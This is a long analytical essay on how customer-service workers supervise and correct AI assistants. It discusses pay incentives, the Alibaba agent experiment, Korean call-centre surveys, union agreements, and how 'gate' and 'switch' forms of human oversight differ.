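A worker's view of their role can also lead them to correct an AI system's output. newmoney's *Η νέα πραγματικότητα στην εξυπηρέτηση πελατών*, a Greek article based on reporting by Business Insider, describes an insurance claims worker in California who gets several calls each shift from an AI agent working for a law firm. Her employer uses another AI system to score her empathy on calls, and it can mark her down for being unhelpful to the law firm's agent. She often corrects these scores by hand because she doesn't think it reasonable to treat an AI agent like a person. She also benefits from a better score, so her view of the role may not be the only reason.

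### Identity or something else?

In the proposed path from identity to involvement, an AI system changes what workers do, and workers then revise their idea of the job. That idea determines which mistakes they see as their responsibility, and so which ones they check or contest and which they let pass.

The evidence for the early links comes almost entirely from interviews. Strich and colleagues interviewed consultants two years after the new version arrived, so the consultants described their old job from memory, and those who felt they had lost standing may have remembered it as grander than it was. The link from responsibility to behaviour has slightly better support, since the supplier's former chief executive confirmed that its software detected manipulation. But this evidence also comes from an interview, and he gave no figures to show whether the consultants who felt most diminished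 altered the most data.

Skill is the most serious rival explanation. At the bank, the people who had lost a valued role were also the ones who knew about loans. An experienced consultant could guess which detail had caused a refusal, whereas a former receptionist might not have been able to. Strich and colleagues warn that errors may go undetected because newcomers lack the knowledge to question a decision. Skill cannot easily explain why newcomers welcomed the end of the discussion, but it could explain most of the difference in who tampered with the data. Similarly, Alibaba's best workers used fewer suggestions, which could reflect either pride in their own replies or less need for help.

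Workload does not explain the bank's case well, because consultants said that CleverLoan gave them more time. It is a more plausible alternative explanation in service centres. Alibaba's workers made less effort after emotional alarms, perhaps because they saw an angry customer as the AI agent's failure rather than their own, or perhaps only because they were busy.

Fear of job loss was probably weaker at the bank than in most call centres. Management did not intend to dismiss consultants, and German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing or downgrading staff whose tasks a machine has taken over. In the interviews, experienced consultants complained mainly about lost authority and respect. The threat is greater elsewhere, but uneven. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that AI is reducing the number of people in contact centres, and Salesforce's chief executive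 said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles. Yet Rogelberg (2026) found in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that employment in overseas call centres was still rising fast.

It is also hard to predict what insecure workers would do. Some might follow the AI closely to avoid blame for departing from it. Others might look for its errors to show that the company still needs them. A worker's idea of the job could influence this choice, in which case insecurity and identity would together affect involvement.

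A service centre could distinguish between some of these explanations with an experiment. It could give workers of similar skill the same assistant and the same number of chats, then tell a randomly chosen half that they are responsible for whether the solution is correct and the rest that they are responsible for how the customer feels. The centre would insert some wrong drafts, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching customers. If the workers responsible for correctness caught more of the errors, skill and workload could not explain the difference. To learn whether workers' identity had changed or they were only following the instruction, the centre would also have to ask them how they saw the job and check whether the difference lasted after it withdrew the instruction.

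## Pay, targets and measurement

A service centre can hold workers responsible for giving correct answers and still pay them in a way that discourages checking. The centre's figures immediately show the time a check takes but not the error it prevents, because nobody records a complaint or second call that didn't happen.

Alibaba's workers were active for about 248 seconds in an average chat. If a worker spent another 30 seconds opening the product page before sending each drafted answer, the check would add 12% to the work. A worker on piece rates with no idle time would finish, and be paid for, about 11% fewer chats. The check would still save the centre working time overall if it prevented at least one return in every eight or so chats, assuming a customer who returns because of a wrong answer needs another average chat.

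But under pure piece rates, the worker who checks gets none of that saving, because the second chat would usually have gone to a colleague, who would have been paid to fix the mistake. A target for handling time puts similar pressure on salaried workers, since the 30 seconds spent checking count against them regardless of their purpose.

### The multitask problem

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks, or one task with several aspects, when some are easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise produce more goods but of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

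In the model, the worker chooses how much effort *t* to put into each task, at a personal cost *C(t)*. The employer gains *B(t)* but observes only imperfect signals of the effort, such as ratings or output. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate *α* for each signal. The employer looks for the rates that maximise

*B(t)* − *C(t)* − ½ *r* *α*ᵀΣ*α*

knowing that the worker will then choose whatever effort is best for the worker. Here *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes how noisy the signals are. The last term is the cost of making someone's pay depend on luck, and it quadruples when the rates double.

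Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given to all tasks. A higher rate for one task then draws attention away from the others, so the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer can measure part of the job well. An employer who wants more of a task can pay for it or pay less for the work that crowds it out.

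A much simpler version shows the effect on supervision. Say a worker divides their attention between their own chats (*a*₁) and chats they supervise (*a*₂), with *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 1, to maximise

*w*₁√*a*₁ + *w*₂√*a*₂

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure how much the worker cares about doing well in each kind of chat, whether for the customer's sake or for the money. The square roots mean that each extra bit of attention to a chat does less good than the one before. At the best split, shifting a little attention either way gains nothing, so *w*₁/(2√*a*₁) = *w*₂/(2√*a*₂), which gives *a*₁/*a*₂ = (*w*₁/*w*₂)².

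Suppose care for the customer has a weight of 1 in both kinds of chat, and a quality bonus adds 1 wherever it applies.

| Where the bonus applies | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Attention to own chats | Attention to supervised chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Own chats only | 2 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

This example uses invented numbers to show how a bonus on one task can leave another with too little attention, even when the worker cares equally about both groups of customers. Removing the bonus restores the even split just as extending it to both tasks does, but only because the example holds total attention fixed. A real bonus may also make people work harder overall.

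The model also has no alarms to direct the worker's attention and no noise in the ratings, and both kinds of chat are equally common and equally in need of help in the model. A goal of 50% is not sensible for a centre like Alibaba's, where only a small minority of chats qualified for the AI agent.

### Alibaba's pay rules

Alibaba's quality bonus multiplied a worker's piece-rate pay by a coefficient. The bonus applied to all chats before the AI agent was introduced, and afterwards it still applied to chats outside the agent's scope. For chats within that scope, Wang and colleagues describe pay by volume and mention no coefficient. They don't say it was absent, but the contrast they draw between the two kinds of chat makes little sense unless it was.

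The volume rule applied whether the agent or a human worker handled the chat, which probably means that it held in both the treatment and the control group. Both kinds of chat also counted equally in workload assessments, so a worker got the same credit for a chat that the agent finished alone as for one in which the worker wrote every reply.

These rules resemble the middle row of the table, and there is some sign that attention moved as the model predicts. In the chats they still handled themselves, workers who had the agent received customer ratings 0.091 points higher, and the chats were about 1.8% shorter. These workers also switched away from the chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat elsewhere. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent taking over part of the workload, which left more attention for the chats that needed a person. The quality bonus would also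 have encouraged workers to spend the freed attention on those chats, so the result fits both explanations.

The experiment cannot separate them because Alibaba randomised the agent and not the pay. If both groups had the same pay rule, a difference in rules cannot explain why ratings fell by 0.412 points in the chats the agent took on. But the same rule can affect two jobs differently. Workers in the control group had to serve the customer to finish a chat and get paid, while supervisors were paid even for chats they never looked at. Volume pay could therefore have contributed to the fall by giving supervisors no financial reason to step in.

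Testing whether pay helps explain the agent's effect on ratings would require four groups of workers, one for each combination of working with or without the agent and with or without the quality coefficient on eligible chats. If the agent lowered ratings less where the coefficient applied, pay would be part of the explanation.

Workers did less after emotional alarms than after technical ones. The pay rule was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference alone, but it may have widened it. Workers paid by volume lose nothing by giving up on an angry customer, whereas the chance of a bonus might lead them to persist.

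A centre that watches only its overall average rating could miss the problem. At Alibaba, the average across all chats rose by a statistically insignificant 0.055 points, because the eligible chats made up only 5.8% of the total and ratings for the others rose slightly.

### Fewer calls, longer calls and unpaid corrections

South Korean banks, insurers and public agencies have quickly adopted AI in their call centres, and workers there describe extra work that their targets don't recognise. The research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call centre workers between 2 September and 21 November 2025 and published the results in January 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *S. Korea* that 60.8% said their working conditions had worsened after AI was introduced, and 63.1% had dealt with complaints about the AI systems. Average daily complaints rose from 8.55 to 10.08, and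 work other than taking calls also increased.

The sample included centres with and without AI, and the percentages probably describe two separate groups, 130 respondents who had AI at work and 38 who didn't. The 60.8% can't be a share of all 168 respondents, because 102 of them would be 60.7% and 103 would be 61.3%. It does match 79 of 130, and 63.1% matches 82 of 130. The 23.7% who expected AI to improve conditions matches nine of the other 38. The hopeful workers and the disappointed ones were therefore probably different people, so the survey doesn't show hopes turning into disappointment.

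The survey also can't show that AI caused the changes. The institute questioned workers only once, so the complaint figures from before AI presumably rest on memory. The institute doesn't explain in its published summary how it found respondents, and a union body may reach members with grievances more easily than others. The most striking claim, that workers "now spend an extra hour after shifts just on post-call processing", is a quotation in the headline and not a survey result, so it is evidence that someone had this experience but not of how many did.

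*What AI overtaking jobs looks like*, published in English by The Korea Times in 2026, gives a clearer idea of the extra work. It draws on the newspaper Hankook Ilbo's interviews with 15 people, including six call centre workers. From around 2022, several financial companies had workers save software-generated transcripts of their calls and check them for spelling and grammar mistakes. Some companies paid an incentive based on the number of transcripts saved. Because this incentive didn't depend on corrections, workers could earn the most by saving every transcript without reading it.

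The same may be happening in telecoms. Jang Yeo-kyung, who directs an information rights institute, said in 비즈한국's *'Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs'* that KT, a telephone company, was understood to be asking call centre staff to verify the content of consultations for its speech-to-text system. Her account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether KT allows time for the task.

Call counts also don't show how long calls take. Lee Young-sun, who handles loan consultations at Hana Bank, told The Korea Times that workers used to take about 200 calls a day and now take 120 to 130, but that the calls are two to three times as long because the AI has dealt with the easy ones. If her figures are right, time on calls has risen by between 20% and 95% while the count has fallen by more than a third. The top of that range would hardly fit into a working day, so her figures are probably rough. But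 her complaint, that the company sees fewer calls per worker and concludes that it needs fewer workers, depends only on calls having become fewer and longer. The federation's survey also found that workers took fewer but longer calls after AI arrived.

At Kookmin Bank, by contrast, a worker quoted in *AI 도입 콜센터, 월급도 깎았다···대체 1순위?*, a 2026 article in the Korean daily 경향신문, says that 70 calls a day used to be reasonable but she now has to take 100 to 120, again with mainly the harder ones left. The bank's AI handled 41.3% of enquiries in 2025, but the bank had also cut its consultants from 1,133 to 869. Changes in a worker's call count therefore depend on staffing as well as on the AI, and the count does not show how much care a call needed at either bank.

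Several Korean companies now use AI to assess the quality of calls. A team leader used to listen to two or three calls picked at random. The software can score far more, and the scores affect workers' rankings and pay. Workers say the software checks how often they use softening phrases, how they balance two polite styles of speech, and even the pitch of their voice. One system deducted points for the number 18, which sounds like a swear word in Korean.

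Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that such scoring could make checking rarer even if the software stopped making silly mistakes. The scoring measures manner more precisely and ties pay to it, while the correctness of the answer is still as hard to measure as before. A worker who pauses to look something up risks sounding less fluent and gets no higher score for being right.

### Paying for checks

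The union at the call centre of South Korea's National Health Insurance Service plans to demand that workers be evaluated mainly on the quality of their consultations instead of the number, according to 박 and 전 in *건보공단 AI 상담 사업, 노조 데이터 제공 ‘보이콧’ 부딪혀* (2026). The union also plans to demand that the agency stop comparing workers' performance with the AI's.

In *열 번이든 스무 번이든 집착적으로 전화* (2026), the same reporters describe how a subsidiary of the insurer Hyundai Marine & Fire moves workers out of its outgoing-calls department as AI takes over, starting with those who have the weakest results. A worker there said colleagues used to call a customer once and move on, but now redial ten or twenty times. This isn't good service, but it is a sensible response to being ranked by results.

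Any reward for checking AI can prompt the same kind of response. Neither of Alibaba's experiments varied pay, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is theoretical, with some supporting observations about sales staff and franchises. The remedies below are therefore proposals. Some centres already use parts of them, such as quality bonuses and call scoring, but that doesn't show whether they make workers catch more of an AI system's errors.

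Extending the quality coefficient to supervised chats, the obvious proposal for Alibaba, would tie pay to very noisy averages. The 302 workers with the agent supervised 11,507 chats in the 17 days, or about 38 each, and customers rate around one chat in six, which leaves six or seven ratings per worker. Individual ratings vary so much that an average of six or seven has a standard error of about 0.7 points, large enough to hide even the fall of 0.412. Workers would also lose money whenever customers disliked the agent's manner, which workers cannot change. The easiest way for them to protect their pay would be to take over every chat early, and the centre would then lose the time the agent saves.

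A more modest option is paid review time. The centre could leave checks out of handling time, or pay by the minute for reading the agent's chats. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this lowers what the worker gives up by checking, without trying to measure how well they check. But a worker could leave the review window open while serving someone else, or scroll through chats without reading them. Activity logs like Alibaba's, which record clicks and typing, would reveal the idle window but not whether a worker who scrolls through a chat is reading it.

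A centre could instead reward workers for overriding the AI when it is wrong. A bonus for every override would simply produce more overrides, so the scheme needs someone to judge which were justified and a penalty for those that weren't. Suppose a justified override earns *b* and an unjustified one costs *c*. A worker who thinks the draft is wrong with probability *p* gains on average by overriding it if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, if

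*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

With a reward of $3 and a penalty of $1, stepping in pays whenever the chance of an error is above 25%. The centre can lower this threshold where a wrong answer would do serious harm, such as wrongly refusing a large refund, and raise it where a needless override would mostly waste time.

The reward for time spent checking shrinks as the AI improves. If one draft in ten is wrong and a check takes 30 seconds, five minutes of checking earns about $3. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes 50 minutes to earn the same. Raising the reward tenfold would restore the incentive but also make cheating more tempting. A worker could enter vague details so that the assistant drafts a wrong answer, then collect the bonus for correcting it. Others might hunt for trivial slips that a reviewer would have to accept as errors. Rewarding workers for leaving good drafts alone, as well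 as for correcting bad ones, would reduce these temptations but require more reviewing.

Such a review is in effect a quality audit, in which someone checks the answer against the order and the rules instead of relying on the customer's mood. A small audit is weak evidence about an individual worker. If a worker lets a wrong answer through in 5% of chats, a team leader who checks three chats has about a 14% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes around 60 chats. Software could easily audit that many, but if it tends to make the same mistakes as the assistant, it will approve the same wrong answers, and workers will learn to agree with it.

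Planting known errors among the drafts, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching customers, would make audits take less work because the centre already knows the right answers. Workers might learn to recognise the planted errors, particularly if they are cruder than real ones, and check only those cases carefully. The centre would have to keep replacing them with new ones based on real mistakes that someone had missed.

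Another solution, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design, is for the employer to group tasks by how easily it can measure them, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weaker incentives. In a service centre, some workers would handle chats on piece rates while others checked the AI's conversations for a fixed wage. The checkers could read slowly without losing money, but they would earn nothing extra for reading well, so the centre would have to rely on their conscientiousness or on the audits it had hoped to avoid.

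## Employment arrangements, division of labour and worker voice

A centre's organisational setting has four features: whether the same workers serve customers and check the AI, who employs them, who may change the AI system, and whether workers can object to it without risking their job or income. Each can change what workers do with an AI system even when the screen stays the same.

The assistant might draft a reply that wrongly upholds the $8 delivery charge on the lamp. A worker employed by the shop may be able to phone the team that wrote the product page, while a contractor's worker may have no contact at the shop and be under orders to follow a script. Someone who handles refunds all day will probably remember that the page promised free delivery, but someone who only approves drafts may not. Reporting the mistake is worthwhile if a team leader can change the rule behind the draft,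 because later drafts will then be right. If managers count every departure from a draft against the worker, it is safest for the worker to send the draft unchanged.

Managers can also use the same software in different ways. In 2022, Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* described employers whose software assessed calls and predicted customers' ratings. Some used the results only for coaching, and workers there adopted the suggestions that made sense to them. Others used them in performance evaluations, which often left out the context of the call. Workers seem well aware of this difference. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecoms call centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece, who mostly attributed their concerns about new technology to the company's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers.

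### Separate supervisors or a combined role

The workers who supervised Alibaba's AI agent also kept serving customers themselves. Wang and colleagues found that customer ratings of the chats these workers handled themselves rose by 0.091 points (between about 0.03 and 0.16, allowing for the margin of error). The workers also switched away from these chats less often, spending six seconds less elsewhere per chat.

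Neither the number of simultaneous chats nor the mix of problems changed measurably. But the chat count includes chats that a worker only supervises, so the likely explanation is that some open chats now needed less attention.

The 0.091-point gain in ratings seems surprisingly large for the time saved. The agent finished about 35% of its chats alone, but these were only 2% of all chats. At the usual 248 seconds of active work per chat, that saved workers about five seconds for each chat they still handled, which roughly matches the six seconds. Customers may care more about having the worker's undivided attention than about the time saved.

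Wang and colleagues use this spillover to discuss whether a centre should employ separate supervisors instead. They reason that specialists would notice customers' frustration and step in sooner and more willingly, but might lose touch with customers' problems, let their skills fade and become exhausted by dealing with frustrated customers. Nobody in the experiment had the specialised role, so the study did not test these effects.

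The figures give a rough estimate of how much specialists would have to improve ratings. Suppose that a centre with separate supervisors loses the whole gain of 0.091 points in the other chats, which were 94.2% of the total at Alibaba. To keep the overall average rating the same, the specialists would have to raise ratings in the remaining 5.8% by 0.091 × 94.2 / 5.8, or about 1.5 points, which is more than three times the 0.412 points that ratings fell when the agent took on these chats. If the agent could handle 18% of chats, reversing that fall would be enough, and with a larger share a smaller improvement would be enough.

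But if the gain came from a lighter load, a centre with separate specialists could achieve the same gain by assigning everyone else fewer chats at once. Only an experiment that compared both arrangements with the same total staff would show whether the combined role has any advantage of its own.

The risk of exhaustion looks more serious. Emotional alarms reached the average Alibaba supervisor only about three times in the 17 days. The agent took on about 650 chats a day, which 15 specialists could have covered at the workers' usual pace of around 45 chats a day each. Each specialist would then have taken over about four frustrated or doubtful customers every day. Rotating workers between the two jobs would spread these customers among more people and keep supervisors' knowledge fresh, but it would give each supervisor less practice.

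### How a correction reaches the system

Under either arrangement, a worker who corrects a mistake helps one customer, and the mistake will recur unless someone changes the system. Herrmann (2025) argues in *Keeping the organization in the loop* that keeping a person in the loop will not work unless the organisation supports that person. He and Pfeiffer developed the idea from research on predictive maintenance, in which software predicts when machines will need repair.

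Managers have to decide who may intervene and when. They also have to train workers to intervene, protect those who do, and inform other departments and partners affected by an intervention. They have to watch for outside changes, such as a new law, that make a once-correct answer wrong. Someone has to review interventions, because a worker's correction can be mistaken, and pass recurring ones on to the technical team. Work also has to be organised so that workers can check the AI's answers. For example, workers could decide on their own answer before they see the AI's.

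Suppose the AI assistant at a power company's call centre confuses Lake Road with Lake View Road, which belongs to a different supply unit, 20 times a day. Workers notice 18 of the errors and spend 40 seconds correcting each one, while each of the other two sends a repair job to the wrong unit. The table shows what happens to this error at two centres with the same assistant and address window. The software logs every correction at both centres, but only the second centre has someone who reads the log.

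| Stage | Centre without a route | Centre with a route |
|---|---|---|
| A worker spots the error | The worker corrects the address, and the software logs the change | The same |
| After one week | The log holds 90 corrections that nobody reads | A team leader sees 90 similar corrections and asks workers about them |
| Decision | Nobody has the job of making one | The team leader asks the technical team for a change |
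| Change | Experienced workers warn new colleagues, if they remember | The technical team makes the assistant offer both streets, and tests this on old calls |
| Afterwards | Workers keep making 18 corrections a day | The team leader tells workers about the change and checks that corrections fall |

Over 250 working days, the first centre spends 50 hours correcting one pair of street names and still misdirects 500 jobs. Its managers see only completed forms, so they may never notice the wasted time, just as they may miss a fault that a workaround hides.

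The second centre's log also misses the errors that workers overlook, so the team leader needs to hear from the supply unit that receives the stray jobs. The technical team has to be careful too, because a change to the system affects every caller. If the team made Lake View Road the default, the system would make the opposite error for people on Lake Road.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes two companies that had parts of such a route. At a pump manufacturer, the customer service division used software to flag unusual readings from customers' pumps. Technicians and data analysts interpreted the warnings together, and the division's analysts worked with the software's developers in weekly meetings.

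The other company was a German car manufacturer that was introducing predictive maintenance. Its plant operators had to inspect the equipment after each warning, and many warnings were false. The operators and other specialists used what they learned to refine the conditions that triggered a warning. Managers worried that these changes would become hard to follow and considered allowing only selected users to make them.

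Herrmann's evidence comes from interviews and group discussions, so it suggests that such a route is workable but doesn't show how many errors the route prevents. The route may also be harder to set up in a service centre, where the person who notices the error usually has another customer waiting.

### Contractors and remote workers

Outsourcing makes the route for reporting faults longer. A contractor's worker who spots the wrong street may have to tell the contractor, which tells the power company, which tells the firm that built the assistant. Each company has its own contract and its own view of which faults are worth fixing. If the power company pays by the call, the contractor earns money when a customer rings again to ask why no repair crew came.

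Gig workers may have no colleagues to consult. Wang and colleagues describe Alibaba's workers as independent remote gig workers who resolve customers' problems individually. Unlike someone in an office, a worker at home cannot ask the person at the next desk whether the agent has made the same mistake before, and so may take a recurring fault for a one-off.

Remote work can also make workers reluctant to complain. *Spatial Control, Precarity, and Union Resistance in Digital Remote Work* (Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim, 2026) draws on interviews, focus groups and a worker survey in American and Canadian call centres. Because workers like working from home, employers who control access to it gain power over them, which they can use to make jobs less secure or to pass on costs. Home working also gives employers more control over how workers communicate with each other and their unions.

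In Isaacs's *Angry callers, complex calls* (2026), an interview published by McMaster University, Sean O'Brady says that workers file fewer grievances because they fear losing the right to work from home. A fall in grievances after a centre moves its workers to remote work is therefore poor evidence that its AI system works well.

Transcripts of every call make speaking up riskier. O'Brady describes employers using transcripts produced by language models to find grounds for dismissing someone, perhaps a worker who complained about conditions or took a lot of leave. Even a very good worker, who handles 45 chats a day and makes a mistake in one of every hundred, would give an employer about 100 mistakes to cite over 230 working days. A worker who wrongly overrides the AI adds another mistake, whereas one who sends the AI's wrong answer can at least say that the system recommended it.

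### What collective agreements say and change

Unions have negotiated limits on this kind of monitoring. According to O'Brady, some North American agreements stop managers from using performance data to discipline workers, and one forbids keyword searches to track calls. Many also contain "bumping rights", which entitle call centre workers to another position in the company if they are about to lose their jobs. Some agreements prevent managers from arbitrarily refusing requests to work from home.

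Worker representatives have more legal support in parts of Europe. Greco (2023) reports on research by Doellgast, Ines Wagner and O'Brady into telecoms call centres in Germany and Norway, where representatives mobilised workers to protect their privacy. Doellgast told Greco that legal rights are crucial to giving workers a say in how employers use technology. O'Brady's team also examined cases in Germany and Italy where employers could monitor teams but not individuals.

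If a centre monitors teams rather than individual workers, a manager cannot tell which worker keeps sending wrong drafts, but the centre can still find the AI's own errors. The team leader who noticed 90 corrections to Lake Road did not need to know who had made them, and workers may record corrections more freely if their names are not attached.

These protections support oversight only indirectly. A worker with bumping rights has less to lose by reporting that the assistant is wrong, but the right does not oblige anyone to fix the assistant. O'Brady says effective union representation helps companies learn about faults in their technology, since frightened workers keep such problems to themselves. He also cites survey evidence that customers get better service when workers have autonomy and do not fear punishment. That link may not be causal, since well-run centres could have both better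 service and freer workers.

It is less clear how much the agreements have changed. Doellgast and colleagues found that local unions resisted employers' control over remote work with uneven success. Just-cause clauses require an employer to have a good reason for a dismissal, but O'Brady says that arbitrators often accept a list of errors from transcripts without seeing that the employer has targeted the worker.

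Survey evidence is also inconclusive. Equitable Growth (2026) reports that unionised American workers were 82% more likely to say that software regularly assigned their schedules and tasks. Their employers may use such software more, or union members may know more about it because their contracts require employers to tell them.

Most collective agreements may not address AI. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* cites a 2024 survey of 148 service unions in 32 countries, mostly European, in which only 20% of the unions had agreements that did.

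Employers' ability to move work elsewhere also limits what unions can achieve. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) compared negotiations and consultations over AI in several countries. These were more effective where employers could not easily escape them, where workers had support for a collective voice, and where unions' solidarity extended to a wide range of workers. A company can often escape them by sending its service centre's calls to a contractor, so an agreement that covers only its own staff may protect few of the people who use the AI.

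### Korean banks that did not ask their workers

South Korean workers say companies have left them out of the decision to introduce AI. Kim Hyun-ju, who has worked in customer service at KB Kookmin Bank for two decades, told The Korea Times that the bank never announced its AI agent to employees. She became suspicious when customers kept asking whether she was human, so she rang the centre and reached the AI, which had been running for nearly a year.

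The National Tax Service told its workers about its AI system only on the day it started. Nam Mi-kyung, who works there, said staff had asked the agency to talk to their union first. Instead they received a sheet of paper and had to teach themselves. Kim Kwan-uk, an anthropologist who studies call centres, pointed out that no law required companies to notify workers when they adopted such systems.

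Kim Hyun-ju believes consulting workers would have led to a better AI agent. One of her examples is convincing. On Mondays, which are so busy that the bank does not let workers take the day off, the AI sent customers messages about minor matters such as dormant accounts, which prompted more calls. Any worker could have suggested another day. But the tax service's AI failed because it did not understand complicated tax questions, and consultation could have warned the agency about this but not fixed it.

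Workers also learn how customers respond to a system. One Korean worker noticed a sharp rise in reports of lost cards after her company introduced AI. Customers had found that the lost-card option connected them to a person quickly, so they chose it and then raised their real problem. A manager who saw only the call statistics might have concluded that more people were losing their cards.

A worker's willingness to depart from the AI's answer also depends on who pays for mistakes. Before Korean call centre workers formed unions, they commonly compensated customers with their own money for errors, and sometimes for customers' misunderstandings. A worker in that position would have good reason to follow the system even when its answer looked wrong.

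Collective pressure also affected who remained to deal with the AI's failures. In late 2023, two subcontractors that handled calls for Kookmin Bank announced they would lay off about 240 workers after the bank decided to rely on AI. The workers protested outside the bank's headquarters because only the bank could change the plan. Unions and politicians objected, and the bank reversed its decision. According to Kim, who campaigned against several such layoffs, company officials now thank her because they would otherwise have been short of staff.

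### What service leaders plan

Many employers outside Korea plan to reorganise this work too. Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders worldwide in September and October 2025 and published the staffing results in April 2026. Three quarters said they were moving workers into new roles, 63% were reducing staff gradually by not replacing people who left, and 31% had laid off frontline workers because of AI or planned to do so by the end of March 2027. The last two groups may overlap.

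Customer service leaders planned far larger staff reductions than they had made. Gartner (2025) reported that only 20% had reduced staffing because of AI by October 2025, while 55% had kept it stable and served more customers. Yet in Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025), more than 80% of organisations expected to have fewer workers within 18 months. The 63% who said they were already shrinking through attrition are hard to reconcile with the 20% who had cut staff, unless many had a policy that had not yet lowered headcount. Gartner forecasts that half of the organisations expecting major AI-driven cuts will abandon those plans by 2027.

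Gartner found that 58% of leaders intended to train workers as knowledge management specialists who would review and curate AI-generated content. This could directly improve oversight, because a worker who noticed a wrong delivery rule could report it to a specialist, provided the specialist had the authority to change it. But a centre that shrinks through attrition has little control over who leaves, and if its most experienced workers go first, it will lose the people best able to do the specialist job.

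## Is oversight part of the work or an addition to it?

A centre that trains specialists to review AI-generated content treats oversight as a separate job. A centre that expects workers to check every reply before they send it treats oversight as part of serving customers. People who favour making it part of the work often run together three claims:

- The service produces nothing unless a worker acts.
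- People can check an AI system's answers well only if they have learned the job by doing it.
- The centre should assign oversight to the people who do the work.

Requiring a worker's approval, requiring their knowledge of the work, and requiring oversight to be part of that work are separate conditions, and none entails the next. A worker who must click "approve" before each refund is necessary to the refund, but could click without knowing anything about refunds. Even if only experienced workers can recognise a bad decision, a service centre could move some of them into a review team. It might have good reason to do so if workers who are serving customers have no time to use what they know.

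### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, precisely define the terms of the causal claim. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective output without it. It is corrective if the process produces an output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it, or change the process itself. They compare constitutive involvement to a gate and corrective involvement to a switch.

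Baum and Laux argue that a person's role changes in kind when they can only veto a machine's actions instead of having to approve them. A widely used scale of automation places approval and veto on neighbouring levels, which implies that the machine has only slightly more authority under a veto. But if a worker who has to approve refunds goes to lunch, the refunds wait, whereas if the worker only has 60 seconds to veto each one, they all go out.

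A person's role also depends on where the process begins and ends. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. In the lamp dispute, where an AI assistant drafts the reply, the worker is a gate if the process ends when the customer receives it. If the process ends when the draft appears on the screen, the assistant completes it alone and the worker can only change the result.

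| Involvement | What happens if the person does nothing | Causal role | When it amounts to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an AI assistant's draft | The customer gets no reply | Constitutive for the reply, corrective for the draft | When the worker checks the facts as well as the tone |
| Watching an AI agent's chats | The agent finishes the chat | Corrective | When the worker knows the rules, has time to look and may take over |
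| Clicking a compulsory "approve" button | The refund waits | Constitutive | When the worker judges each refund and may refuse it |
| Entering loan applications without power to overrule the decision | No application goes in | Constitutive for the application, neither for the decision | Never, because the consultant has no authority over the decision |
| Reviewing last week's logs | The outputs stand and the faults continue | Corrective, but only for later chats | When the reviewer can get the system changed |

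The loan consultants are the hardest to classify. Some of them altered customers' details to reverse refusals, which fits the definition of corrective involvement. But they had no authority to do this, so being able to change an output is not enough to count as oversight.

The timing of a log review limits what it can correct. A reviewer who reads last week's chats can prevent similar mistakes next week but cannot help last week's customers. If the centre held all refunds until the review, the reviewer could still stop a bad one, and Baum and Laux would class this with live supervision despite the delay. If each refund also needed the reviewer's signature, the reviewer would be a gate. A manager can also intervene in advance, for example by capping the refunds an AI agent may give without approval and adjusting the cap as results come in.

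Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. They conclude that oversight is always a corrective role. On this view, the worker in the lamp dispute oversees the assistant because she can reject its draft, and being the only one who can send the reply adds nothing to her oversight. A supervisor who reads a good chat and leaves it alone also contributes to oversight because they would have stopped a bad one, even though the good chat would have turned out the same without them.

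### The case for building oversight into the work

The best recent argument for the claim about knowledge is Li's (2026) *Metis AI*, a conceptual paper without data. *Metis* is a Greek word for practical knowledge that people gain through experience and cannot easily write down. Li's main example is an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. The oncologist may do all of this work on a computer, but Li argues that an AI system cannot make the plan and leave the oncologist to review it, because judging the plan means working through the whole decision again.

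Li calls the alternative "human-in-the-lead", in which the person does the task and the AI system helps. Li's target is "human-in-the-loop" design, meaning that a person reviews the AI's finished recommendation. (Baum and Laux use the same phrase for a person the process cannot do without, which is nearly the opposite.)

Applied to service centres, the argument runs as follows:

1. Judging an AI system's answer requires local knowledge.
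2. Workers gain that knowledge by doing the work.
3. A reviewer who lacks it must either redo the judgement or defer to the AI.
4. Therefore, the people who do the work should oversee the AI.

The last step goes beyond Li, who argues that people should lead certain tasks but does not discuss how a service centre should assign its checks.

The power company's address errors support the premise that catching mistakes takes local knowledge, since a wrong street in the right town looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the area. But anyone can see that a phone number lacks a digit, that a customer paid 653 and got back 598, or that one order received two refunds, and simple software could flag all three. Even in the lamp dispute, where experience helps mainly by prompting the worker to check the product page, anyone who compared that page with the draft would notice the conflict.

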